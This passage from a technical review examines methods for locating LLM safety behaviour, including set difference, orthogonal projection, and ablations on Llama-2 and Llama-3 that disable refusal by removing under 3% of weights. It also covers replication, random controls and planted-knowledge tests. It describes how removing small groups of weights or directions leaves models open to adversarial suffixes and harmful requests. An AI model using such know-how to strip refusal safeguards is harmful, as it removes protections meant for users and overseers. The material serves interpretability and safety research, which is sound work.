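| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

D and F have the lowest sums, so they are redundant. If the researcher wants two safety units and one utility unit, sorting by score difference makes A and B the safety units and C the utility unit. E is left over, so it becomes shared. This is odd because B has the second-highest utility score, while E scores modestly on both safety and utility.

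Now suppose the utility scores were twice as large. Li and Kim score units by the variance of their activations, so this would happen if activations on the utility prompts were about 1.4 times as large. The top two units by difference would then be A and E, and B would become the shared unit, even though the model's refusals had not changed.

Set difference with lists of two gives a different answer. The top two for safety are B and A, and the top two for utility are C and B, so removing the utility units from the safety list leaves only A. Doubling the utility scores doesn't change their order, so the result stays the same.

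| Group | Set difference, either scale | Score difference | Score difference, utility doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | A, B | A, E |
| Utility | C | C | C |
| Shared | B | E | B |
| Redundant | D, E, F | D, F | D, F |

Li and Kim standardise their scores within each layer, which should prevent this problem. Doubling every utility score in a layer also doubles their average and standard deviation, so the change cancels out, provided the researcher standardises the safety and utility scores separately before subtracting one from the other. If the six units formed one layer, A would have a standardised difference of 2.03, B 0.48 and E 0.40. A and B would be the safety units on either scale, but B would be only just ahead of E.

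The variance score and the standardisation both come from *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to make models smaller. For labelling, standardisation has the disadvantage of giving every layer the same spread of scores. In a layer that has little to do with refusal, the raw safety scores may be tiny and nearly equal, but some units will still stand out after standardisation.

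Set difference avoids the problem of scale but depends on how long each list is. In the example, cutting the utility list to one unit leaves only C on it, so B joins A as a safety unit. Cutting the safety list to one unit instead leaves only B, which is also on the utility list, so the model appears to have no safety units. The rule also counts a weight that ranks just below the utility cut-off as unimportant for utility, just like a weight with a score of zero.

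### Orthogonal projection

A researcher can't cross directions off a list in the same way, because a safety direction and a utility direction are usually neither identical nor perpendicular. Wei and colleagues therefore remove only the part of the safety directions that lies outside the utility directions. Their ActSVD method supplies the top directions for each dataset. Let Π_s be the operation that keeps the part of an output along the top safety directions and drops the rest, and let Π_u do the same for utility. For a weight matrix *W*, they compute

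ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

and replace *W* with *W* − Δ*W*. The formula works from right to left: take the output of *W*, keep its safety part, then drop whatever also lies along the utility directions. (*I* leaves an output unchanged, so *I* − Π_u removes the utility part.)

For example, an output might have two numbers, with (1, 0) as the utility direction and (0.6, 0.8) as the safety direction. An output entirely along the safety direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0), keeping the part it shares with utility and losing the rest.

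An output that lies entirely along the utility direction changes from (1, 0) to (1, −0.48). Its utility component stays the same, as intended, but it gains a component perpendicular to the utility direction because the original output also pointed partly along the safety direction. If the safety and utility directions were perpendicular, the output would not change. When they overlap, the rule protects general ability only if later layers make little use of components outside the top utility directions.

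Projection also needs cut-offs, because the researcher has to decide how many directions count as safety directions and how many as utility directions.

### Removing safety weights and directions from Llama-2

Wei and colleagues tested both of their rules in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They measured attack success in three ways:

- with ordinary harmful requests;
- with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an algorithm has optimised to make models comply;
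- with repeated sampling, where the model answers each request five times without its usual chat formatting, and one harmful answer counts as a success.

The unmodified 7B model refused essentially all the ordinary requests. This selection from the published results shows how the outcome varies with the size of the removed group:

| Model | Removed | Ordinary requests | Adversarial suffix | Repeated sampling | Average accuracy |
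|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| 7B | 2.10% of weights | 70% | 99% | 91% | 53% |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| 7B | Up to 6 of 4,096 directions | 71% | 97% | 92% | 58% |
| 13B | 0.66% of weights | 30% | 82% | 83% | 60% |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 96% | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| 13B | Up to 120 of 5,120 directions | 41% | 97% | 91% | 61% |
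| 13B | Up to 120 of 5,120 directions, other cut-offs | 91% | 100% | 95% | 52% |

Set difference identifies the weights, and projection identifies the directions. In every case, removing a small group badly weakens the model's defences against at least some attacks. These results are the evidence for the widely quoted claim that safety depends on less than 3% of the weights.

How specific those weights are to safety depends on the test. With 0.86% of its weights removed, the 7B model still refused 94% of ordinary harmful requests and kept its full accuracy, but it had almost no resistance to adversarial suffixes. To make it comply with most ordinary harmful requests, Wei and colleagues had to remove more than twice as many weights, and accuracy fell from 58% to between 51% and 53%. They describe the effect on utility as mild, but guessing would score 37.5%, so a fall to 51% is a loss of about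 a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

Subtracting the utility list helps preserve accuracy. When the researchers excluded only the top 1% of utility weights, removing the resulting group, 0.63% of all weights, reduced accuracy by four points. When they excluded the top 7%, removing a larger group, 0.86% of all weights, caused no measurable loss.

In the same results, removing the top 5% of utility weights from the top 5% of safety weights left 2.41% of all weights. Just over half of the top safety weights were therefore also top utility weights, compared with the one in twenty expected if the rankings were unrelated. The overlap (IoU), the number of weights in both groups divided by the number in at least one, is about 0.35.

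Wei and colleagues also calculated the overlap separately for each layer of the 7B model. It was lower in the feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, than in the attention layers. For directions they used a comparable measure:

φ = ‖U_uᵀ U_s‖² / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The columns of *U_u* and *U_s* are the top 100 utility directions and the top 100 safety directions. The measure is 1 when one set of directions lies entirely within the space spanned by the other, and 0 when the two sets are perpendicular. It would be 0.36 in the two-number example above. It was also lower in the feed-forward layers, so these may be a better place to look for units that serve mainly one purpose, at least in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

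Projection, which works on directions, had a clear advantage over set difference, which works on weights, only in the 7B model. There, projection raised attack success on ordinary requests to 71% without lowering accuracy, while set difference reached 70% only with a five-point drop in accuracy. In the 13B model, projection was slightly ahead at about 60% accuracy, but the setting that ended most refusals lowered accuracy to 52%, compared with 54% for set difference. Changing six directions out of 4,096 is also less local than the count suggests, because each direction can involve every weight in the matrix.

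*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds that the directions that strongly affect behaviour amplify both usefulness and harmfulness, and that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions. It concludes that no linear method can separate safety from the rest of what a model has learned.

That conclusion is compatible with the ablation results, because projection works even when the safety and utility directions overlap. It removes what remains of the safety directions after the utility part is taken out, and losing that remainder can disable refusal even if most of the mechanism is shared. The ablations show that the remainder is necessary for refusal, but not that it is sufficient.

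Removing the weights ranked lowest for safety made the 7B model slightly more resistant to attacks, so some of them may work against refusal. In the 13B model, the effect depended on the scoring method. Removing the weights ranked lowest by SNIP slightly improved resistance to repeated sampling, but removing those ranked lowest by Wanda reduced it. Removing weights at random was much more harmful. With 10% removed, the 7B model's accuracy was below 50% and it refused less reliably.

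### Removing three of the four groups

Li and Kim (ICLR 2026) applied score difference to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the safety, utility and redundant groups in separate tests. They report accuracy and the models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. They also tested attacks with and without a system prompt, the instructions given to a chat model before the user's request.

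| Model | Group removed | Share of units | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | – | 6.49 | 58.3% | 3% | 18% |
| | Safety | 1.3% | 6.76 | 56.9% | 19% | 84% |
| | Utility | 13.3% | 180.2 | 42.7% | 23% | 48% |
| | Redundant | 14.8% | 8.32 | 55.5% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | – | 7.74 | 61.2% | 2% | 29% |
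| | Safety | 1.4% | 9.06 | 57.6% | 80% | 93% |
| | Utility | 6.8% | 269.2 | 44.4% | 16% | 24% |
| | Redundant | 6.6% | 8.52 | 60.8% | 1% | 24% |

The table gives the two attack columns because the averages printed for Llama-2 don't match them. With the safety units removed, for example, the printed average is 66%, but the mean of 19% and 84% is 51.5%. The averages for Llama-3 are correct.

The safety label has the best support. In Llama-2 without the system prompt, removing the safety units, which were 1.3% of all units, raised attack success by 66 percentage points. Removing more than eleven times as many redundant units raised it by one point.

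With the system prompt, however, Llama-2 still refused 81% of the harmful requests after losing its safety units, so other parts of the model must be able to produce refusals when the instructions encourage them. In Llama-3, the system prompt gave hardly any protection.

The safety units also affect more than safety, though Li and Kim describe them on their project page as linked "exclusively (relatively)" to it. Removing them from Llama-3 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and raised perplexity by 17%, which is more damage than removing a redundant group almost five times as large.

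Accuracy falls by about the same amount per unit removed, whether the units are safety or utility units. In Llama-2, each 1% of units removed lowered accuracy by about 1 point for the safety group and 1.2 for the utility group. In Llama-3, the figures were 2.6 and 2.5. Accuracy understates the damage from losing the utility group, because it can't fall much below chance. Without their utility units, both models scored exactly 25% on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options. Perplexity separates the groups much better. Removing Llama-2's safety units raised its perplexity by only 4%, while removing its utility units raised it 28-fold.

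Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. Li and Kim's scores for single benchmarks are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if each test had 200 questions. If so, the average over six benchmarks would have a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, about as large as the drop in accuracy from removing Llama-2's safety units.

Removing the **utility units** greatly reduced general ability. In Llama-2 it also weakened refusal, raising attack success from 3% to 23% with the system prompt and from 18% to 48% without it. One explanation is that refusing requires ordinary language ability, in which case many of these units belong in the shared group.

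Another explanation is that a model with a perplexity of 180 often writes nonsense, which a test based on refusal phrases would count as a successful attack. Llama-3 gives some evidence against this explanation. Its perplexity rose even further, yet attack success without the system prompt fell from 29% to 24%.

The label "redundant" fits fairly well in Llama-3, where removing these units hardly changed accuracy and slightly reduced attack success. It fits less well in Llama-2, where perplexity rose from 6.49 to 8.32 and accuracy fell by 2.8 points, twice the loss from removing the safety units. The redundant group was much larger, so the damage per unit was small, but the group as a whole did contribute to the model's performance.

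A unit with a constant activation has a variance score of zero, but the next layer may rely on that constant. When An and colleagues prune such a unit, they add its average contribution back as a fixed offset. With this correction, pruning 20% of the original LLaMA-7B raised perplexity from 12.62 to 14.62, while an uncorrected method based on Wanda raised it to 22.12. If a researcher deletes low-variance units without the correction, some of the damage may come from losing those constants.

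An and colleagues also show why one measure of utility isn't enough. At a pruning ratio of 20%, the Wanda-based method gave higher average accuracy on seven common-sense benchmarks than the unpruned model, but worse perplexity at every model size they tested. Judging by accuracy alone, one would have classed the removed units as harmful rather than merely redundant.

Their experiments included a model with 65 billion parameters, much larger than those in the labelling studies. At a pruning ratio of 50%, its perplexity rose 1.9-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for the 7B model, which suggests that the larger model had more spare capacity. It had no such advantage at 20%. The experiments measured only general ability, so they don't show whether a large model's spare units are also unimportant for safety.

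**Shared units.** Subtracting the other groups leaves about 70% of the units in Llama-2 and 85% in Llama-3. Li and Kim interpret this group as general knowledge that both safety and utility draw on. However, their rule puts a unit here whenever its scores aren't extreme enough for any other group, as with unit E in the example, so it doesn't test that interpretation. They report no ablation of the shared group. A useful ablation would have to remove smaller samples, because removing 70% of a model would ruin it whatever those units did. Until someone runs that test, "unsorted" would be a more accurate name for these units than "shared".

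### Choosing the cut-offs

Li and Kim tried several group sizes, measured safety and utility after each removal, and kept the sizes that worked best. Wei and colleagues searched cut-offs between 0.1% and 90% and published the best combinations. They tested on 100 harmful prompts they had not used for scoring, but they also used the test results to choose the cut-offs.

As a result, the ablations aren't independent tests of the labels. If researchers choose a group because removing it damages safety but not utility, they can't cite that pattern as confirmation that the group is special. Trying many cut-offs and reporting the best also tends to exaggerate the effect, because some combinations will do well partly by luck. Researchers can address both problems by choosing the cut-offs with one set of prompts and benchmarks and reporting the results on another.

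This criticism applies more to the exact sizes than to the existence of a small group that matters for refusal. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference between 66 points and one point when the group with the larger effect is eleven times smaller. But the figures "1.3%" and "less than 3%" depend on how much damage to utility the researchers accepted and which attacks they used. With different cut-offs, Wei and colleagues could have reported a group of 0.46% of the weights. Removing that group left the 7B model open to 94% of the attacks with adversarial suffixes but only 6% of ordinary harmful requests.

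The two percentages also refer to units of different sizes, since each of Li and Kim's neurons and channels involves thousands of individual weights. An and colleagues, whose pruning method Li and Kim adapted, typically remove attention channels in blocks of 128, the width of a whole attention head in LLaMA-7B. So the smaller percentage doesn't mean that Li and Kim located safety more precisely.

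## Checking that a group is not an artefact of the data or the method

Even if removing a group of units ends refusal, other prompts might have led researchers to different units, and units picked at random might have worked as well. A claimed safety group should therefore pass four tests:

- Changing the group changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- Changing it has little effect on anything else.
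- Different collections of harmful prompts lead to the same units.
- The group has more effect than random units that match it in number, layer and size.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose all of these checks except the comparison with random units. They point out that earlier studies measured the effects of changing a group but did not check whether different data lead to the same group.

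### Repeating the search with other prompts

Li and colleagues reran four published methods. The first, from Wei and colleagues, scores weights with SNIP and Wanda. The second, from Zhao and colleagues, searches for neurons. The third, NLSR, trains LoRA matrices for safety and selects their largest entries. The fourth, SafeLayer, identifies whole layers.

For the first three, they used ten collections of harmful prompts covering a mix of harms. One was the collection the method's developers had used, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of questions and answers labelled by type and severity of harm. They also ran each method on ordinary instructions to find utility units, removed these from all ten safety groups, and measured the overlap again.

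| Method | Unit | Models | Prompts per collection | Overlap of ten groups | After removing utility units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13B-Chat, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight | Same as for SNIP | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of a matrix | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
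| NLSR | Entry of a LoRA matrix | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

An overlap of 1 would mean that all ten searches found exactly the same units. To see what chance would produce, suppose that two searches each pick a fraction *p* of the units at random. A given unit is in both groups with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore about

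p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For groups with 1% of the units, this is 0.5%. For *n* random groups, the same reasoning gives

pⁿ / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For ten groups that each contain 1% of the weights, the overlap expected by chance is about 10⁻¹⁹, so even in a model with 7 billion weights, randomly chosen groups would almost certainly have no weight in common. The measured overlap for SNIP at this size in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0.29, so the searches are clearly not selecting weights at random.

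The ten searches are also far from agreeing completely, but their overlap of 0.29 is a strict measure because it counts a weight as shared only if all ten find it. The share of each list made up of this common core must lie between 31%, if every other weight is on nine lists, and 80%, if every other weight is on only one.

Removing utility weights lowered the overlap in this example from 0.29 to 0.18, which can happen only if utility weights are more common in the core than in the lists as a whole. The searches therefore overlap partly because they all find weights that the model needs for ordinary text. They overlap less on the remaining weights, which are the ones a company would want to freeze.

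The figures for NLSR are harder to interpret. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to the model's weights, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. Two training runs could therefore make the same change to the model even if different entries in their matrices are large.

### How similar the prompts were

A group of neurons can look more stable than it is if the datasets used to test it resemble one another. Li and colleagues showed this with Zhao and colleagues' neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They added the ten collections one at a time and recalculated the overlap each time, excluding utility neurons. When they began with the original collection and then added the PKU-SafeRLHF samples, the last sample lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, as if the groups were converging. When they added the original collection last instead, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

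The nine samples were nearly identical in meaning, according to a text-similarity model, while the original collection was slightly different. Testing stability by resampling a single dataset would have missed the larger drop. But even the similar samples didn't lead to the same neurons. The final overlap was 0.19, so the overlap among the nine samples alone must have been about 0.25.

Li and colleagues also searched on one kind of harm at a time. For SNIP and Wanda, they used cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. More similar topics led to more similar groups of weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. However, five topics make only ten pairs, and the SNIP correlations for the 7B model were not statistically significant. For Zhao and colleagues' neurons, they used twelve topics, and the correlations were weaker, between 0.12 and 0.28. So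 the choice of topics seems to matter more when the units are single weights.

### The failed replication for whole layers

SafeLayer is a method for finding a run of consecutive layers in the middle of a model. Its first stage compares the activations for pairs of prompts to find where the model begins to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. Li and colleagues repeated this stage with ten collections of harmful prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and Phi-3-mini. All ten collections led to much the same layers.

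The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers. Researchers multiply the weights in a range of layers by a constant and count how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. If the constant is above 1, extending the range to another safety layer should increase refusals, while extending it to an irrelevant layer should reduce them.

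Li and colleagues could not reproduce this stage. The code for counting refusals was not available, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human on a sample of answers. They could not match the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model on the original 731 questions. They then tried two new sets of 731 questions. For Llama-2, the counts peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 instead of at a single layer. For Llama-3, they peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28.

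The missing code might explain why the counts differ from the published ones, but not why the results vary between sets of questions, since the judge was the same for all of them. The layers where a model starts to distinguish harmful prompts are therefore repeatable, but the boundaries of a group of layers that controls refusal are not.

### Correlated neurons

Other searches have been more consistent. Behrouzi and colleagues select neurons with a probe. When they changed the random seed for training the probe, the selected neurons overlapped by 76.8% on average. The overlap was about 90% for Llama models and between 63% and 74% for Qwen2.5 and Phi. When they changed the harmful prompts instead, it was above 90% for most models.

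Oddly, a new seed changed the selection more than new prompts did. One reason may be that the harmless prompts and the rest of the probe's set-up stayed the same when the harmful prompts changed. Chen and colleagues' overlap of more than 95% also came from repeating the training with different seeds, so it is weak evidence that the selection would stay the same with different data.

Correlated neurons are a likely cause of disagreement between searches. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined neurons that are supposed to signal when a language model is giving a false answer. They trained probes on the 348,160 feed-forward neurons of Gemma 3 4B, using a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Across three sets of questions, the probes kept 22 neurons in total, and 19 of these had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had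 left out.

The penalty tends to make the probe keep only one of a set of correlated neurons, and small changes in the data can determine which one. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the data, the average overlap between selections ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. When they used a penalty that spreads the coefficients over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were among the top-ranked ones.

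The unstable groups still contained useful information. A probe trained on general trivia also worked on biomedical questions, where it ranked a false answer above a true one 87% of the time. A separate search on the biomedical questions found mostly different neurons, and no neuron appeared in the groups for all three sets of questions.

The evidence that the model uses these neurons is weaker. Switching off the trivia group lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues call this drop significant, but their test compares it with the unmodified model. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not depend on which neurons were chosen.

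For detecting false answers, it doesn't matter which of several correlated neurons a probe uses. The choice matters more for freezing neurons, because further training can still change the ones that the search left out.

### Random heads and the best possible edit

Besides removing units, researchers often test a group by editing its activations or weights and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines how much a successful edit proves.

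They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 1,024 attention heads. The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method called inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then changed the output *o_h* of each selected head:

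o_h → o_h + α σ_h u_h

Here *u_h* points from the head's average activation for false answers towards its average for true ones, *σ_h* is the spread of activations in that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not score well by giving true but uninformative answers.

For comparison, Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random heads and repeated this with 16 different random groups. Editing the probe-selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many random groups had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

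The comparison was unfair, however, because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the edit. If a head's activations separate true and false answers poorly, its probe is inaccurate and its *u_h* is also likely to be poor, so the random heads might have worked with a better edit.

Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each group. They gave the model pairs of true and false answers and trained it to favour the true ones, using a method similar to DPO. The edit could only change a layer's output in this way:

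change in output = (a · o) × Σ W_h b_h

The sum covers only the chosen heads. *W_h* contains the head's existing output weights, *b_h* is a trainable vector, and *a · o* is a weighted sum of head outputs that sets the strength of the edit for each token.

Editing the 16 probe-selected heads this way worked about as well as training with no restriction on the heads. But the same groups of random heads as before often did equally well, so the probe-selected heads' original advantage had come from the simple edit.

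Sixteen heads may be enough to produce almost any behaviour. To check this, Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as training across all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be sufficient on their own (95% confidence interval roughly 70 to 430).

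The additive design of transformers helps to explain this result, since later layers can respond to a useful addition whichever head it comes from.

The edit was also less local than "a single head" suggests, because although it could write only through the chosen head, the factor *a · o* could use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. This makes success at a random head less surprising. Edits at the probe-selected heads could also use the outputs of every head in the layer, so this doesn't restore the case for selecting those heads.

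Those heads did keep a small advantage when the model only had to compare given answers instead of writing its own, so they may be more involved in recognising true answers than in producing them.

The experiment covers one behaviour in one 7B model, but the same problem affects safety research. Chen and colleagues found that patching random neurons did not restore refusal, but they tested only one edit. If training only the selected neurons makes a model safer, researchers need to train random neurons in the same way before attributing the improvement to the selection.

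### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Even accurate information about where a model stores something may not show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, such as which country a university is in.

They located each fact with causal tracing, which has three steps:

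1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the correct answer becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

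A value of 1 means that restoring those layers fully recovers the answer. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success as the increase in that answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%, and the tracing effect alone explained only 1.6%.

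ROME may exaggerate the contrast because its average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation within a layer to explain. Hase and colleagues so also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five, and other goals, including erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to get the correct answer from a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing.

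One suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, an edit in one layer can override information added in other layers. Causal tracing may still correctly show where the unedited model carries the fact.

This is a concern for anyone trying to protect refusal by freezing the units behind it, because training could change the rest of the model in ways that override those units. A direct test is needed to show whether ordinary fine-tuning does this, and the published results on freezing conflict.

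### Safety directions and general learning

Safety directions need the same checks as weights and neurons. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues ran these checks on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They began with the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model from which its developers made it. This difference, the alignment update, includes whatever the model learned about safety. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to find the *k* strongest directions of the update. They then fine-tuned the chat model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples and kept only the part of the new update, Δ, that lay along those directions:

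Δ_kept = U_k U_kᵀ Δ

The columns of *U_k* are the *k* directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful training than for maths.

Ponkshe and colleagues used two random controls. One replaced the strongest directions with a random selection from the same alignment update, and the other took directions from a random matrix. In all cases, the fraction of the update that remained was roughly proportional to *k* and about the same for maths and harmful training. However, the effects on behaviour depended on which directions were used, as these results show for *k* set to a quarter of the available directions. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

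| Model | Measure | Before training | Full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter, same update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Maths accuracy | 13% | 36% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Maths accuracy | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The strongest directions preserved more of both kinds of learning than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, and that the directions have no special link to safety.

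The results for the 1B model support this well. The strongest quarter of directions preserved 35% of the gain in maths, compared with 13% to 17% for random directions. For harmfulness, it preserved 39%, compared with 20% to 24% for random directions.

In the 7B model the two kinds of learning differ more. The strongest quarter of the alignment directions preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness, while random directions preserved 10%. For maths, they preserved 40% and 30% of the improvement, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar pattern. Its strongest directions preserved 32% of the increase in harmfulness, against 12% to 17% for random directions, and had no advantage in maths. So in the larger models the strongest alignment directions may be specially connected to harmful learning, even though they also carry useful learning.

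In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues found no way to exploit such a connection. They trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less.

They also compared the main directions of the updates from maths training, harmful training and alignment. If there were a separate safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because they change safety in opposite directions. That pair did not overlap most in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped more. Some of that overlap may arise because both updates started from the same chat model, while the alignment update started from the base model.

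### Whether the unedited model uses the group

An edit can show that a location is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not whether the unedited model uses that location. So although editing randomly chosen heads worked in Alpaca-7B, the unedited model may still rely on a few particular heads for truthfulness.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, provide good evidence for this distinction. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, and looked for attention heads that focus on the relevant part of a picture. By varying the question, the images and the tokens whose attention they measured, they obtained twelve groups of 100 heads. They tested every group in two ways:

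- **steering**, which forces the heads to attend to one part of the image, to see whether this changes the answer;
- **masking**, which stops the heads from attending to the image at all, to see whether the model needs them.

None of the twelve groups steered the model significantly better than random heads from the same layers, but masking gave very different results. One group had a steering score of 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random controls. Yet masking this group lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.126, while masking random groups had almost no effect. That drop was 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random groups.

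General damage can't explain the drop. Kadir and Sonntag also masked groups likely to cause such damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads, and these scored no higher than 0.025. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B also depended on the selected heads, although the effects were smaller. The steering result may depend on the very strong edit Kadir and Sonntag copied from earlier work, because some groups did seem to beat random heads in a pilot with weaker steering.

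The ablations by Wei and colleagues and by Li and Kim resemble masking, so the success of random edits doesn't undermine them, but they still need suitable controls. Li and Kim compared their safety units with redundant units, which they had chosen for their low scores. Random units from the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

Random neurons matched to the selected ones in number and layer may still be an inadequate control. If the selected neurons are unusually active, switching them off disturbs the network more than switching off random ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this by shifting the activations of random and selected neurons by the same amount, relative to each neuron's normal variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting random neurons had only about 1% of the effect of shifting neurons selected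 for a particular language. It also affected the target language and other languages equally, whereas shifting the selected neurons mainly affected the target.

A group that changes with the data may still be useful. Li and colleagues present their results as a check on consistency, not as proof that the methods fail to protect models. Several different groups could each contain enough of the refusal mechanism to make a difference. But freezing one of them may not be enough if the model can also refuse, or lose its refusals, through units outside it. The overlap between groups doesn't show whether freezing one is enough, or which of two differing groups is closer to the truth. For that, researchers need models with planted knowledge, where they know the right answer.

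### A checklist of controls

Before treating a group as the location of a behaviour, researchers should:

- test the group on prompts and benchmarks that played no part in choosing the cut-offs;
- repeat the search with prompts from different sources and about different harms, since new samples from one dataset are too similar;
- report the overlap before and after removing utility units, together with the overlap expected by chance, and give figures for pairs as well as for all the groups together;
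- check whether units outside the group are highly correlated with those inside it;
- compare the group with many random groups that match it in number of units, layers and size of change;
- search for the best edit at random locations too, if the evidence comes from editing or training;
- remove or mask the group as well as editing it, to find out whether the unedited model needs it;
- test general ability and coherence, and include control groups that should cause general damage;
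- repeat the tests with smaller and larger groups;
- sample several answers to each harmful request.

The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence can be. If *b* of *R* random groups do at least as well as the selected one, Kadir and Sonntag calculate the p-value as

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

When a group is compared with random groups, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random group, 0.048 with 20 and 0.004 with 250. A single random group can also be misleading because random groups vary widely. In the steering test, scores for individual random groups from matching layers ranged from −0.34 to +0.84.

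Sampling several answers matters because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports testing four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with five random seeds at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much answers vary. All four models refused some prompts in some runs and answered them in others. A small change in attack success after an ablation could therefore be due to sampling alone.

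## Testing localisation methods where the right answer is known

Repeated searches and random controls can show that a method is unreliable, but not that it found the right units, because nobody knows which units those are in an ordinary trained model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method's choices against another's is circular. The comparison measures only how far the methods agree, and both may be wrong. For example, two scores that favour highly active neurons will both select a neuron that is highly active on all text.

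Researchers can test a localisation method by planting information in a model. They choose some weights, teach the model something new by changing only those weights, and then check whether the method finds them. The right answer doesn't depend on any score, because they chose the weights before the model saw the data.

### Planted sentences

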